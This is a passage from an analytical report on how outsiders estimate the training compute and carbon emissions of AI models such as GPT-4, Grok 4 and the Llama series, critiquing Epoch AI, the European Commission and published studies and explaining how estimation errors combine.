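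Developers also learn to get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI tried to allow for this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. In its tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, was 4.6 times too high. Estimators can't correct for this if they don't know how efficient a secret model is.

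Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than those on the curves and was probably more efficient, so the estimate would have been too high. Epoch AI also left out reasoning models such as o1, which do extra computation while answering and may therefore score higher than their training compute would suggest. This makes the method of little use for the reasoning models that leading developers now sell.

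Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude these estimates from any study of how performance depends on compute. Including them would be circular. If a researcher estimates a model's compute from a curve of scores against compute and then plots the model on the same chart, its point lies on or near the curve by construction. Adding ten such points to ten real ones could make the typical scatter around the curve look 29% smaller without any new evidence.

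The circularity would also hide gains in efficiency. If a developer reached a given score with 10²⁵ FLOP where older models needed 2 × 10²⁵, the curve would still assign the new model 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a researcher using that figure would conclude that efficiency hadn't improved. Epoch AI's database has a field for the estimation method, so users can filter out entries estimated from benchmark scores. A few entries are harder to classify, such as those for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2, which combine benchmark scores with hardware details.

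### GPT-4 and models compared with it

For the most closely guarded models, estimators rely on leaks, interviews and vague announcements. Epoch AI notes that developers sometimes say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. If "trillions" could mean anything from 2 to 20 trillion tokens, the highest compute estimate would be 10 times the lowest, even if every other input were known.

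The leaked details about GPT-4's training are unusually specific. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, cites an analysis of leaked data by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to the analysis, OpenAI trained the model on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, the chips could have done between 6.1 × 10²⁵ and 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. At 30–40% utilization, they would have done 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 33% utilization.

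If the leak is accurate, the main uncertainty is utilization, since the training time varies by only about 10%. The leak's accuracy is a larger uncertainty. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" entry, a label that allows a factor of about 31 in either direction. The range would run from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with an upper end above the estimate for Grok 4. That range seems too wide for a model with a reported chip count and training time.

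Any error in the GPT-4 figure carries over to estimates for other models. The AI company Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI raised this to 10²⁵ because Inflection had reported that much for the weaker Inflection-2. If GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure for Inflection-2.5 would be 1.2 × 10²⁵.

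### Costs and clusters

Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, based mainly on Anthropic's indication that training cost "a few tens of millions" of dollars. The calculation divides the cost by the price of a chip-hour and then applies the hardware formula. For instance, $30 million at $2 per H100-hour buys 15 million hours, which at 40% utilization gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The result depends most on the meaning of "a few tens of millions", which could reasonably be anything from $20 million to $90 million, a factor of 4.5. Epoch AI's range for the price of an H100-hour, $1.50 to $3, spans a factor of 2.

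OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a rare case in which two kinds of indirect evidence can be compared. Epoch AI's 2025 list put its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and other evidence to estimate that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about two to nine times the benchmark figure.

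The low end of that range combines two low guesses and the high end combines two high ones, so the true value is more likely to be near the middle, where the two estimates disagree more. They agree only if cluster size and training time were both at the low end and utilization was about 21%. Cluster size is the most important unknown in the hardware estimate, and its high value is 2.5 times its low value.

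### GPT-5

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) doesn't estimate it directly, but argues that it was probably less than GPT-4.5's. New techniques for training reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Applying those techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could manage while competitors were catching up. Epoch AI therefore concludes that OpenAI put more post-training into a smaller model. This reasoning about OpenAI's options supports a ranking of the two models by training compute better than it supports a specific figure for GPT-5.

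Outsiders can use a model's price and speed as a starting point for estimating its size. To generate a token, chips must do about two operations per active parameter and load the parameters from memory, so larger models usually cost more to run and respond more slowly. But the price also includes an unknown profit margin, and newer chips can run a much larger model at the same speed.

Suppose an estimator infers from a model's price and speed that it has 50 to 200 billion active parameters. The estimator must still assume a number of training tokens, say 20 to 80 trillion. The parameter-token formula then gives 6 × 10²⁴ to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 16. Each guess contributes a factor of four, but the token count is the weaker one because it can't be inferred from the finished product.

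Another estimate of GPT-5's training compute starts from Kourabi and Patel's report that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If reinforcement learning made up between almost none and half of GPT-5's total compute, that total was between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of that range comes from the uncertainty about GPT-4o, and the whole estimate depends on the report being right about the base model.

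### Grok 4

Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by starting from what it knew about xAI's previous model, Grok 3, and making assumptions about how much more training Grok 4 received. Its FLOP and chip-hour figures both rely largely on xAI's public statements, which it warns "are often vague". Transformer reports that some observers think xAI has done a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

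Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for 102 days. Those hours could supply at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the H100's peak dense 16-bit rate. The table shows the utilization each claim would require.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Utilization needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 11% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 57% |
| 10²⁷ | 114% |

The highest claim is impossible with these chip-hours unless xAI did much of the training in 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's figure also requires higher utilization (the share of the chips' peak performance actually used) than the 30–50% its documentation gives as typical. In its study of research spending, Epoch AI assumed 15–35% for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning. At 15–35% utilization, the same chip-hours would give 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

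Either the chip-hour estimate is too low, the FLOP estimate is too high, or xAI used 8-bit numbers for part of the run. Until xAI says more, the chip-hour estimate depends on the assumed increase over Grok 3, and converting it to FLOP depends on utilization. A range of 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be easier to defend than a single figure.

### GPT-6

Even less is public about the training of GPT-6, which OpenAI released in 2026. *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), an article on the Chinese gaming site 3DM, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The article uses the name of a product that is a rack of 72 chips, so a program that took it literally would count 100,000 racks, or 7.2 million chips.

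If 100,000 chips each have a dense 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP per second, they can do 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per day at full speed. A 30-day run at 20% utilization would use 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a 150-day run at 50% would use 1.6 × 10²⁷. Training time differs by a factor of 5 between these two runs, and utilization by a factor of 2.5. OpenAI could therefore narrow the range more by publishing the run's start and end dates than by publishing its utilization.

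## How far estimates fall from disclosed figures and from each other

Estimators usually judge the error in a figure from the quality of its inputs. Comparing estimates with the actual training compute would be better, but few developers publish it. The available tests therefore compare two estimates for the same model, or estimated carbon emissions with disclosed ones.

### Epoch AI's confidence labels

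Epoch AI grades the entries in its database as Confident, Likely or Speculative. Each label stands for a range that should contain the true value for about 90% of entries.

| Label | 90% range | Range for an estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ | Published figures, or only utilization assumed |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10²³ to 10²⁵ | Further details missing, such as the number format |
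| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | 3.2 × 10²² to 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Training time and hardware mostly guessed |

The typical error should be much smaller than these factors. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, half of the Confident entries are within a factor of 1.6, half of the Likely ones within 2.6 and half of the Speculative ones within 4.1. But one Confident entry in ten can still be wrong by more than a factor of 3. Epoch AI's FAQ leaves out the 90% figure, so its short description of Confident records as accurate within a factor of 3 sounds like a guarantee.

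Staff assign the labels by judgement. They label an entry Confident if the developer published the training compute, parameter count and dataset size, or if the estimate needed no assumptions. Otherwise, they consider how far each assumption could be wrong.

Epoch AI gives each entry a single confidence label for training compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever of the three is least certain. If a developer publishes a model's exact training compute and parameter count, but Epoch AI can only guess the dataset size to within a factor of 10, the entry is labelled Likely. The same entry would be labelled Confident if Epoch AI had left the dataset size blank. A researcher who keeps only Confident entries therefore discards some good compute figures.

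According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute redefined the labels as 90% ranges on 19 June 2024, when it launched the database on its "Data on AI" webpage. The changelog doesn't include the earlier definition or any sign that staff regraded older entries, so labels in copies of the database from before that date may not stand for the same ranges.

Epoch AI's methods page gives a tested error rate for number formats but none for its confidence labels. In principle, it would be simple to test the labels against training compute figures that developers published later. If the labels are accurate, about five of 50 such Confident entries should be wrong by more than a factor of 3. If 15 were, the ranges would be too narrow. Even a good result might not apply to secretive developers, whose models are harder to estimate.

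### Comparing the two formulas on 23 models

Erben and colleagues used both the parameter-token formula and the hardware formula to estimate training compute for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information. The two estimates for a model differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

At least one pair of estimates must have differed by a factor of about 2.5 or more, well above the average of 1.4. Erben and colleagues divide the larger estimate by the smaller, so the ratio can't be below 1. If all 23 ratios were between 1 and 2 and averaged 1.4, their standard deviation could be at most about 0.5, but it was 0.68. Erben and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sevilla and others as finding that the two methods differ by a factor of 2 at most, but at least one pair in their own sample exceeds that limit.

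They also report an R² of 0.897 for a line fitted through the 23 pairs. R² compares the scatter around a line with the total spread of the data:

**R² = 1 − (variance of the scatter ÷ variance of all the values)**

An R² of 0.897 means that the scatter has 10.3% of the total variance. Its standard deviation is the square root of that, or 32% of the total standard deviation. The more the models differ in size, the more scatter this allows. If the models are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, an R² of 0.897 corresponds to these errors:

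| Largest model ÷ smallest model | Typical scatter around the line |
|---|---|
| 100 | Factor of 1.5 |
| 10,000 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 1 million | Factor of 3.6 |
| 100 million | Factor of 5.5 |

A dataset that runs from small academic models to Llama 3.1 405B can have a high R² even if the hardware and parameter-token estimates for a typical model differ by a factor of 3 or 4. A high R² mostly means that both formulas give higher estimates for large models than for small ones. It is also unaffected by a constant ratio between the estimates. If every hardware estimate were exactly three times the parameter-token estimate, all the points would lie on a straight line and R² would be 1.

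Erben and colleagues don't say whether they fitted the line to FLOP or to its logarithm. If they used FLOP, the few largest models mostly determine the result.

They propose that developers report both estimates to the regulator, which would then use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). For estimates of 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 1.18 × 10²⁴. They say this reduces the average difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18, and they base their 20% allowance for untracked operations on that figure. But the geometric mean of two different numbers is always closer to each of them than they are to each other, whether or not either is correct. If the lower estimate in this example is right, the geometric mean is 18% too high. If both estimates are at most half the true value, the geometric mean is also at most half.

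The two formulas can agree and still both be wrong if they share an error. If a developer calculated utilization from six operations per parameter, as Reflection did for Beam, both estimates contain that constant. If the constant should be 7.6, as it may be for the code-writing model CWM, both estimates are 21% too low but can still match. Both can also use the same wrong token count or leave out the same stage of training.

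The 23 models are also unusually well documented, since their developers published the inputs for both formulas. When an estimator has to guess a model's token count or cluster size, the estimates could be much further apart.

### A cross-check on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to check the operation count against the chip-hours. The model card for the series, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest model. At the dense 16-bit peak, the chips could have done:

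30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The simple operation count of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies 35% utilization, and the more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ implies 37%. Meta's own figures are a little higher. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% in the long-context stage.

Time lost to interruptions probably explains most of the difference. Meta measured utilization while training was running, but the chip-hours presumably include the interruptions. Training was interrupted 466 times in one 54-day period, or about once every three hours. Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. At 41% utilization for 90% of the time, the hardware formula gives 4.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the detailed count.

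The close match is partly luck, because 90% is only a lower limit and Meta doesn't say how many hours it spent at each utilization. The lowest combination, 38% utilization for 90% of the time, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the highest, 43% with no lost time, gives 4.7 × 10²⁵. Both are within 17% of the detailed count. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization would get 4.4 × 10²⁵, 8% above the detailed count.

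The check shows that Meta's chip-hours, token count and training speed are consistent with each other. It would have revealed a misread unit or a missing month of training. But it is a weak test of the number of operations per token, because Meta needed that number to calculate utilization.

### The Commission's "Model H"

A second cross-check gives a very different result. The European Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models to illustrate the two formulas and justify its threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models. Seven are language models, and the Commission used the parameter-token formula for all of those except Model H. It describes Model H as having 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours of training on 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the highest figure of the eight.

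These details match Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in September 2024. Its model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, gives the same chip, the same number of hours and a parameter count of 1.23 billion. The card also gives a token count of "up to" 9 trillion, so the parameter-token formula gives:

6 × (1.23 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) = 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's figure. It would make Model H the smallest of the eight instead of the largest, and put it below the threshold the examples are meant to support.

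Attention can't account for a gap this large, because the constant would have to be about 60 instead of 6. If Meta used fewer than 9 trillion tokens, the gap is even wider. The assumed utilization is a more likely cause. The operation count implies that the chips ran at only 5% of their peak, and Meta's other small models also have low figures:

| Model | H100-hours | 6 × parameters × tokens (FLOP) | Implied utilization | Estimate from chip-hours at 40%, divided by operation count |
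|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10²³ | 14% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 460,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 11% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10²² | 5% | 7.9 |

The operation counts for the 70B and 8B models use 15 trillion tokens, the approximate figure on their model card. Including attention would raise the counts for the smaller models somewhat, but not enough to remove the pattern. If the operation counts are right, estimates from chip-hours for the two smallest models would be off by more than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for estimates it labels Confident, even though Meta published the exact hours.

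Distillation may explain part of the gap. Meta made the Llama 3.2 models by removing part of a larger network (pruning), then training what was left to match the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Running those two models takes about 1.6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, 21 times as many as training the 1B model takes. If Meta ran them during training, the chips performed far more operations than the parameter-token formula includes.

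But they can't have processed every token in the reported hours. Processing 9 trillion tokens would take them 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 370,000 H100-hours supply only 1.3 × 10²⁴ even at full 16-bit speed. Meta also lists the time spent generating soft labels in a separate column, totaling 86,000 hours, which suggests that the 370,000 hours exclude this work. Even if they included all of it, the Commission's method would still give 7.6 times the operation count after those hours were subtracted.

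The 3B model has 2.6 times as many parameters as the 1B model but took only 24% more hours. The extra 90,000 hours correspond to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP of additional training, which implies a utilization of 33%, which is ordinary. If hours rise linearly with parameter count, each model also needed about 314,000 hours regardless of its size. These fixed hours could have come from running teacher models during training, from chips waiting for data, or from a stage of training the larger network before pruning.

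Two models are too few to choose between these explanations, which imply very different totals. If teacher models ran for those 314,000 hours at 40% utilization, they used about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Adding the 1B model's own training brings the total to 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP, not far below the Commission's figure. If the chips were mostly idle, the total is about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. Poor efficiency in small models is probably at least part of the explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B also has a low implied utilization and its model card doesn't describe distillation as part of its training.

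The two totals might also have different legal consequences. For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and it isn't obvious whether running a teacher model does.

Erben and colleagues recommend a closer look whenever the two formulas disagree widely, and this case supports that advice. Taking the geometric mean of the two estimates would be less helpful, because the result, 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, is too high if the chips were sitting idle and too low if teacher models were running.

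### Estimated and disclosed emissions

Wang and colleagues tested their estimates against a larger set of disclosed figures, covering 292 open models, though these were for carbon emissions. Ignoring whether each estimate was too high or too low, the median relative error was 0.32 and the average was 0.42. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 of the disclosed figure, and 82% were within a factor of 3.

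The researchers calculated these results after removing the models with the largest and smallest errors. They describe this trimming inconsistently, saying that they kept the central 95% of the models but removed 5% from each end, which would leave 90%.

Trimming has little effect on the shares of estimates within a factor of 2 or 3. Suppose it removed 15 models from each end. The 15 most accurate estimates were surely within a factor of 2, and at worst the 15 least accurate were all outside a factor of 3. Putting all 30 back would then lower the two shares to about 72% and 79%. The median wouldn't change, because trimming removed equal numbers from each end. The average relative error could change a great deal. A single estimate that was 2,048 times too high, which could result from misreading chip-hours, would add 7 to the average for the full 292.

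Excluding some disclosures at an earlier step may have improved the results more. Wang and colleagues rejected 46 of 338 disclosures, 13 of them because the values seemed implausible, which left the 292 models. A plausibility check is a reasonable way to remove obvious mistakes, but it also tends to remove the disclosures that disagree most with an estimator's expectations. If all 46 counted as failures, about 68% of the 338 estimates would be within a factor of 3 of the disclosed figures.

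Some of the disclosed figures are calculated rather than measured. Meta calculated its emissions from chip-hours and the chips' maximum power, adjusted for other electricity use in the data centre. When a model's training hours are available, Wang and colleagues' main method also multiplies hours by power. Both results then depend on the same hours, so comparing them mostly tests assumptions about electricity and can't show whether the hours are right.

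Many of the 292 models also belong to the same families and share hardware, documentation and reporting methods, so they are not all separate tests. For example, two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion have the same disclosed emissions, 11.25 tonnes, and the same estimate, 13 tonnes.

The paper's table of examples gives too favourable an impression of the estimates' accuracy. It compares estimates with disclosed figures for 14 models, and all 14 estimates are within a factor of 2. If 74% of estimates are that close, 14 chosen at random would all be that close only about 1.5% of the time.

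Wang and colleagues expected an uncertainty of 5–15% for their top tier of well-documented models, but the median error in this test was 32%. Missing details may partly explain the difference. Only 179 models in the whole study came with a training time, so at least 113 of the 292 lacked one.

### Tests with hidden data

Wang and colleagues also tested how well they could estimate emissions for poorly documented models. They took a random 70% of their well-documented models, hid some of the details and estimated the emissions again. In one version they kept the FLOP figure, and in the other they kept the parameter count but not the FLOP figure. They compared the results with their estimates from the full documentation.

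| Information kept | Models | Median relative error | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 312 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Parameter count only | 123 | 0.99 | 1.92 |

In both versions they also kept the chip family and the carbon intensity of the local grid. This makes the test easier than the real task, because often neither is available for models in the lower tiers.

These relative errors are worse than they look. Always guessing zero would give a relative error of exactly 1 for every model, because the error would equal the true value. Estimates from parameter counts have a median error of 0.99, which is barely better. At the 90th percentile, both methods do worse than guessing zero, with errors of 1.20 and 1.92.

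The reason is that the relative error of an underestimate stops at 1. The same value therefore corresponds to different factors depending on the direction of the error:

| Relative error | If the estimate is too high | If the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.3 times too high | 1.5 times too low |
| 0.57 | 1.6 times too high | 2.3 times too low |
| 0.99 | 2.0 times too high | 100 times too low |
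| 1.20 | 2.2 times too high | Impossible |
| 1.92 | 2.9 times too high | Impossible |

Wang and colleagues write that 90% of the FLOP-based estimates "differ by no more than ~1.2×". That number is a relative error, so 90% of the estimates are at most 2.2 times the disclosed figure, with no limit on how low they can be. The wording wrongly suggests that they are within 20%. Because the relative error of an underestimate can't exceed 1, the test also doesn't support their conclusion that estimates from parameter counts are accurate to an order of magnitude. An estimate 50 times too low would have a relative error of only 0.98, slightly better than the median.

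Meta's models show how this works in practice. Entering the operation counts from the earlier table into Wang and colleagues' formula for H100s, with the carbon intensity implied by Meta's own figures (0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour), gives:

| Model | Disclosed emissions (tonnes) | Formula (tonnes) | Too low by a factor of | Size of relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,930 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
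| Llama 3.1 70B | 2,040 | 670 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 420 | 110 | 3.8 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 133 | 34 | 3.9 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 107 | 15 | 7.0 | 0.86 |

All five estimates are too low by a factor of 3 or more, yet every relative error is below 1. Errors of this size can be easy to miss when researchers report only relative errors. Reporting the factor error, as Wang and colleagues did in their test against disclosed emissions, would avoid this problem. Five models from one company aren't enough to show that the formula gives low estimates in general.

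Estimates based on FLOP also did poorly when measured in tonnes, with an average error of 62 tonnes. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, all the well-documented models together account for about a third of total emissions, or 20,000 tonnes. Even if the 312 models in the test produced all of that, they would average about 63 tonnes each, so guessing zero for every model would give an average error of about 63 tonnes. A few very large models dominate the average error, so the formula may still be useful for ordinary models.

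A proper test of a fitted formula uses models left out of the fitting. Wang and colleagues fitted their formulas to well-documented models, then tested them on a sample of those same models with details hidden. They say they used the "exact" formulas from the paper and don't describe refitting them without the sampled models, so the test probably measures how well the formulas describe data they were fitted to.

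This flaw may have little effect, because the FLOP-based formula has only five fitted numbers and removing any one of several hundred models would hardly change it. Leaving out all of one developer's models at a time would be a harder test, since models from the same developer tend to resemble each other. It would also better match the real task of estimating emissions for a developer that has disclosed nothing. Poorly documented models may still differ from well-documented ones in ways that neither test would reveal.

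Both of Wang and colleagues' tests measure errors in emissions, so they are weak evidence about errors in training compute. An emissions estimate can be right because a compute figure that is too low offsets a power figure that is too high. In the hidden-data test, the researchers also treat the FLOP figures as known, although they estimated many of them with the parameter-token formula. If all the FLOP figures were 20% too low, the fitted emissions formula would have a larger constant term, but the predicted emissions and the test results would be the same.

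## How errors in constants carry into totals

Without a disclosed figure to compare with, an estimator can still estimate the likely error from how far off each input could be. The usual methods are to change one input at a time, combine the errors with a square-root formula, or draw the inputs at random. These also work for the total of many models, but only if the estimator separates shared errors from independent ones.

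### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input, keeps the others fixed and recalculates the result. The invented model from the first section has 10 billion parameters, 2 trillion training tokens and an estimate of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose the estimator knows the parameter count to within 5% and the token count to within 20%. The constant c could be between 5 and 8, depending on the model's design and the length of its training texts.

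| Input changed | Range | Estimate (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| c | 5 to 8 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Training tokens | 1.6 to 2.4 trillion | 0.96 to 1.44 |
| Parameters | 9.5 to 10.5 billion | 1.14 to 1.26 |

The table ranks the inputs, with c first, but doesn't give their combined error. Setting all three to their lowest values gives 0.76 × 10²³ FLOP, and setting all three to their highest gives 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. That range is too wide, because three unrelated inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

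In a product, a 10% change in any input changes the result by 10%. But when Wang and colleagues estimate a model's emissions from its training compute alone, they raise FLOP to the power 0.829, so a 10% higher FLOP figure raises the emissions estimate by only 8%.

### The square root of the summed squares

Small relative errors in a product add up. If one input is 3% too high and another is 2% too high, the product is about 5% too high. But if the inputs are independent, one error may be positive and the other negative, so on average they partly cancel. The typical error of the product is then smaller than the plain sum:

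**Relative error of a product ≈ √(a² + b² + …)**

Here a, b and so on are the standard deviations of the inputs, each as a share of that input's value. The formula is standard and appears in the measurement guide of JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international standards and measurement bodies.

Estimators usually have ranges instead of standard deviations. If every value in a range is equally likely, the standard deviation under the guide's method is half the width divided by √3. For c, half the width is 1.5, so the standard deviation is 0.87, or 13% of the midpoint of 6.5. The same conversion gives 12% for the token count and 3% for the parameter count. The combined error is √(13² + 12² + 3²), or 18%. Simply adding the three percentages would give 28%.

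Because the errors are squared, the largest ones account for most of the combined error. Knowing the exact parameter count would leave the combined error at about 18%, while knowing the exact value of c would reduce it to 12%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the same formula in its guidelines for national greenhouse gas inventories, which also add up products of uncertain figures. In its updated guidelines, the IPCC (2019) describes the formula as reasonably accurate when inputs are independent and their uncertainties are below about 30%. Many inputs to compute estimates have larger uncertainties.

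### Random sampling

The third method, Monte Carlo simulation, can handle large errors and inputs that depend on each other. A computer picks a random value for each input from its assumed range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. For the invented model, the middle 90% of the results run from about 0.9 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a much narrower range than the one between the two extremes.

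Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used this method in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* to find the uncertainty in their cost estimates. *Unveiling the Uncertainty in Embodied and Operational Carbon of Large AI Models* (2025) proposes a probabilistic method for carbon estimates, arguing that existing methods ignore uncertainty.

Repeating a simulation more times makes its result steadier but can't correct a badly chosen range. If the true c is 9 and the computer only draws values between 5 and 8, the answer will be wrong whether it makes a thousand draws or a million.

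### Why large errors need logarithms

Wang and colleagues put the uncertainty for the least documented models in their study at ±120%. These models account for 7% of the study's emissions, or about 4,200 tonnes. Taken literally, ±120% gives a range of −840 to 9,240 tonnes, but emissions from training can't be negative.

The problem comes from treating a large error as symmetric. If ±120% is a 95% range on a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 60% of the estimate, and roughly one random draw in twenty is negative. The IPCC (2006) recommends a lognormal distribution for such cases. In this distribution the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so the quantity itself is always positive. The conversion keeps the average and the standard deviation the same:

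- The standard deviation of the logarithm is √ln(1 + 0.6²), or 0.55.
- The median is the average divided by √(1 + 0.6²), or 0.86 of the average.
- The 95% range runs from 0.86 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.55) to 0.86 × e^(1.96 × 0.55), or from 0.29 to 2.54 times the average.

So ±120% becomes −71% to +154%, and the emissions are between 1,200 and 10,700 tonnes.

Logarithms also make it easy to combine errors that an estimator has stated as factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its inputs, so the square-root rule applies to the logarithms without any approximation. If one input is within a factor of F and another is within a factor of G, with the same probability, the product is within a factor of

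**e^√((ln F)² + (ln G)²)**

For example, an earlier range for GPT-5 came from guesses about its active parameters and training tokens, each within a factor of 2 of its middle value. Multiplying the two lowest values and the two highest values gave a range of 6 × 10²⁴ to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 4 on either side of the middle estimate. If the errors in the two guesses are independent, the combined factor is only 2.7, and the range narrows to between 9 × 10²⁴ and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But developers often train larger models on more tokens. If OpenAI did too, the two inputs tend to be high or low together, and the appropriate range is closer to the wider one.

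### Shared and independent errors in a total

Suppose each estimate in a dataset has two errors: a shared error S, which is the same for every model, and an independent error U, which is different for each. A model that accounts for a share w of the total changes the total by w × (S + U). The shares add up to 1, so over all the models the shared part adds up to S, while the independent parts partly cancel. Applying the square-root rule gives

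**Relative error of the total = √(s² + u² Σw²)**

where s and u are the standard deviations of the shared and independent errors, and Σw² is the sum of the squared shares. For n models of equal size, Σw² is 1 ÷ n. The table uses u = 0.5:

| Models in the total | Σw² | Error with no shared part | Error with s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 52% |
| 10 of equal size | 0.1 | 16% | 22% |
| 100 of equal size | 0.01 | 5% | 16% |
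| 1,000 of equal size | 0.001 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 100, one with half the total | 0.25 | 25% | 29% |

Adding models to the total reduces only the independent part of the error. If the shared error s is 15%, a total over a million models would still have an error of 15%. That value is realistic, since uncertainty in c alone contributes 13% if c could be anywhere from 5 to 8.

One very large model can also keep the independent part of the error high. If one model in 100 makes up half the total, the other 99 add little to the error, and the independent errors cancel only as much as they would across four equal models. Wang and colleagues estimate 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, about a seventh of their total for 5,227 models. Because of that one model, the independent errors can cancel no more than they would across about 54 equal models, however many small models the study adds.

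JCGM illustrates shared error with ten 1,000-ohm resistors, all checked against the same reference resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. When the ten are connected in series, their total resistance has an uncertainty of 1 ohm. The square-root rule would give 0.32 ohms, which is too low because any error in the reference affects all ten in the same direction. In a compute dataset, an error in c likewise shifts every estimate that uses it in the same direction.

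The formula for totals can be checked against a worked example in the IPCC's updated guidelines, which estimates methane from dairy manure stored in three ways. All three estimates use the same herd size, animal weight and manure per animal, but each has its own storage share and emission rate. The square-root rule, which treats the three estimates as unrelated, gives an uncertainty of 35.2%, while random sampling gives 37.2%. With the common inputs treated as shared, s = 20.6%, u = 36.1% and Σw² = 0.72, so the formula gives 36.8%, which accounts for most of the gap.

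An assumed constant usually introduces both shared and independent errors. Suppose an estimator assumes 40% utilization for every model, but the true values average 33% and range from 20% to 45%. The difference between 40% and 33% is a shared error that makes the total about a fifth too high. The differences between individual models and the 33% average are independent errors, which mostly cancel in the total.

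A simulation must draw a shared constant once per round and use it for every model. If it draws a new c for each of 100 equal models, the error that c adds to the total shrinks from 13% to 1.3%, even though c is as uncertain as before. For fully shared inputs, the IPCC advises combining the categories first and then applying the uncertainty once, which avoids this mistake. For compute, that means adding up parameters × tokens for all the models and then multiplying the sum by c.

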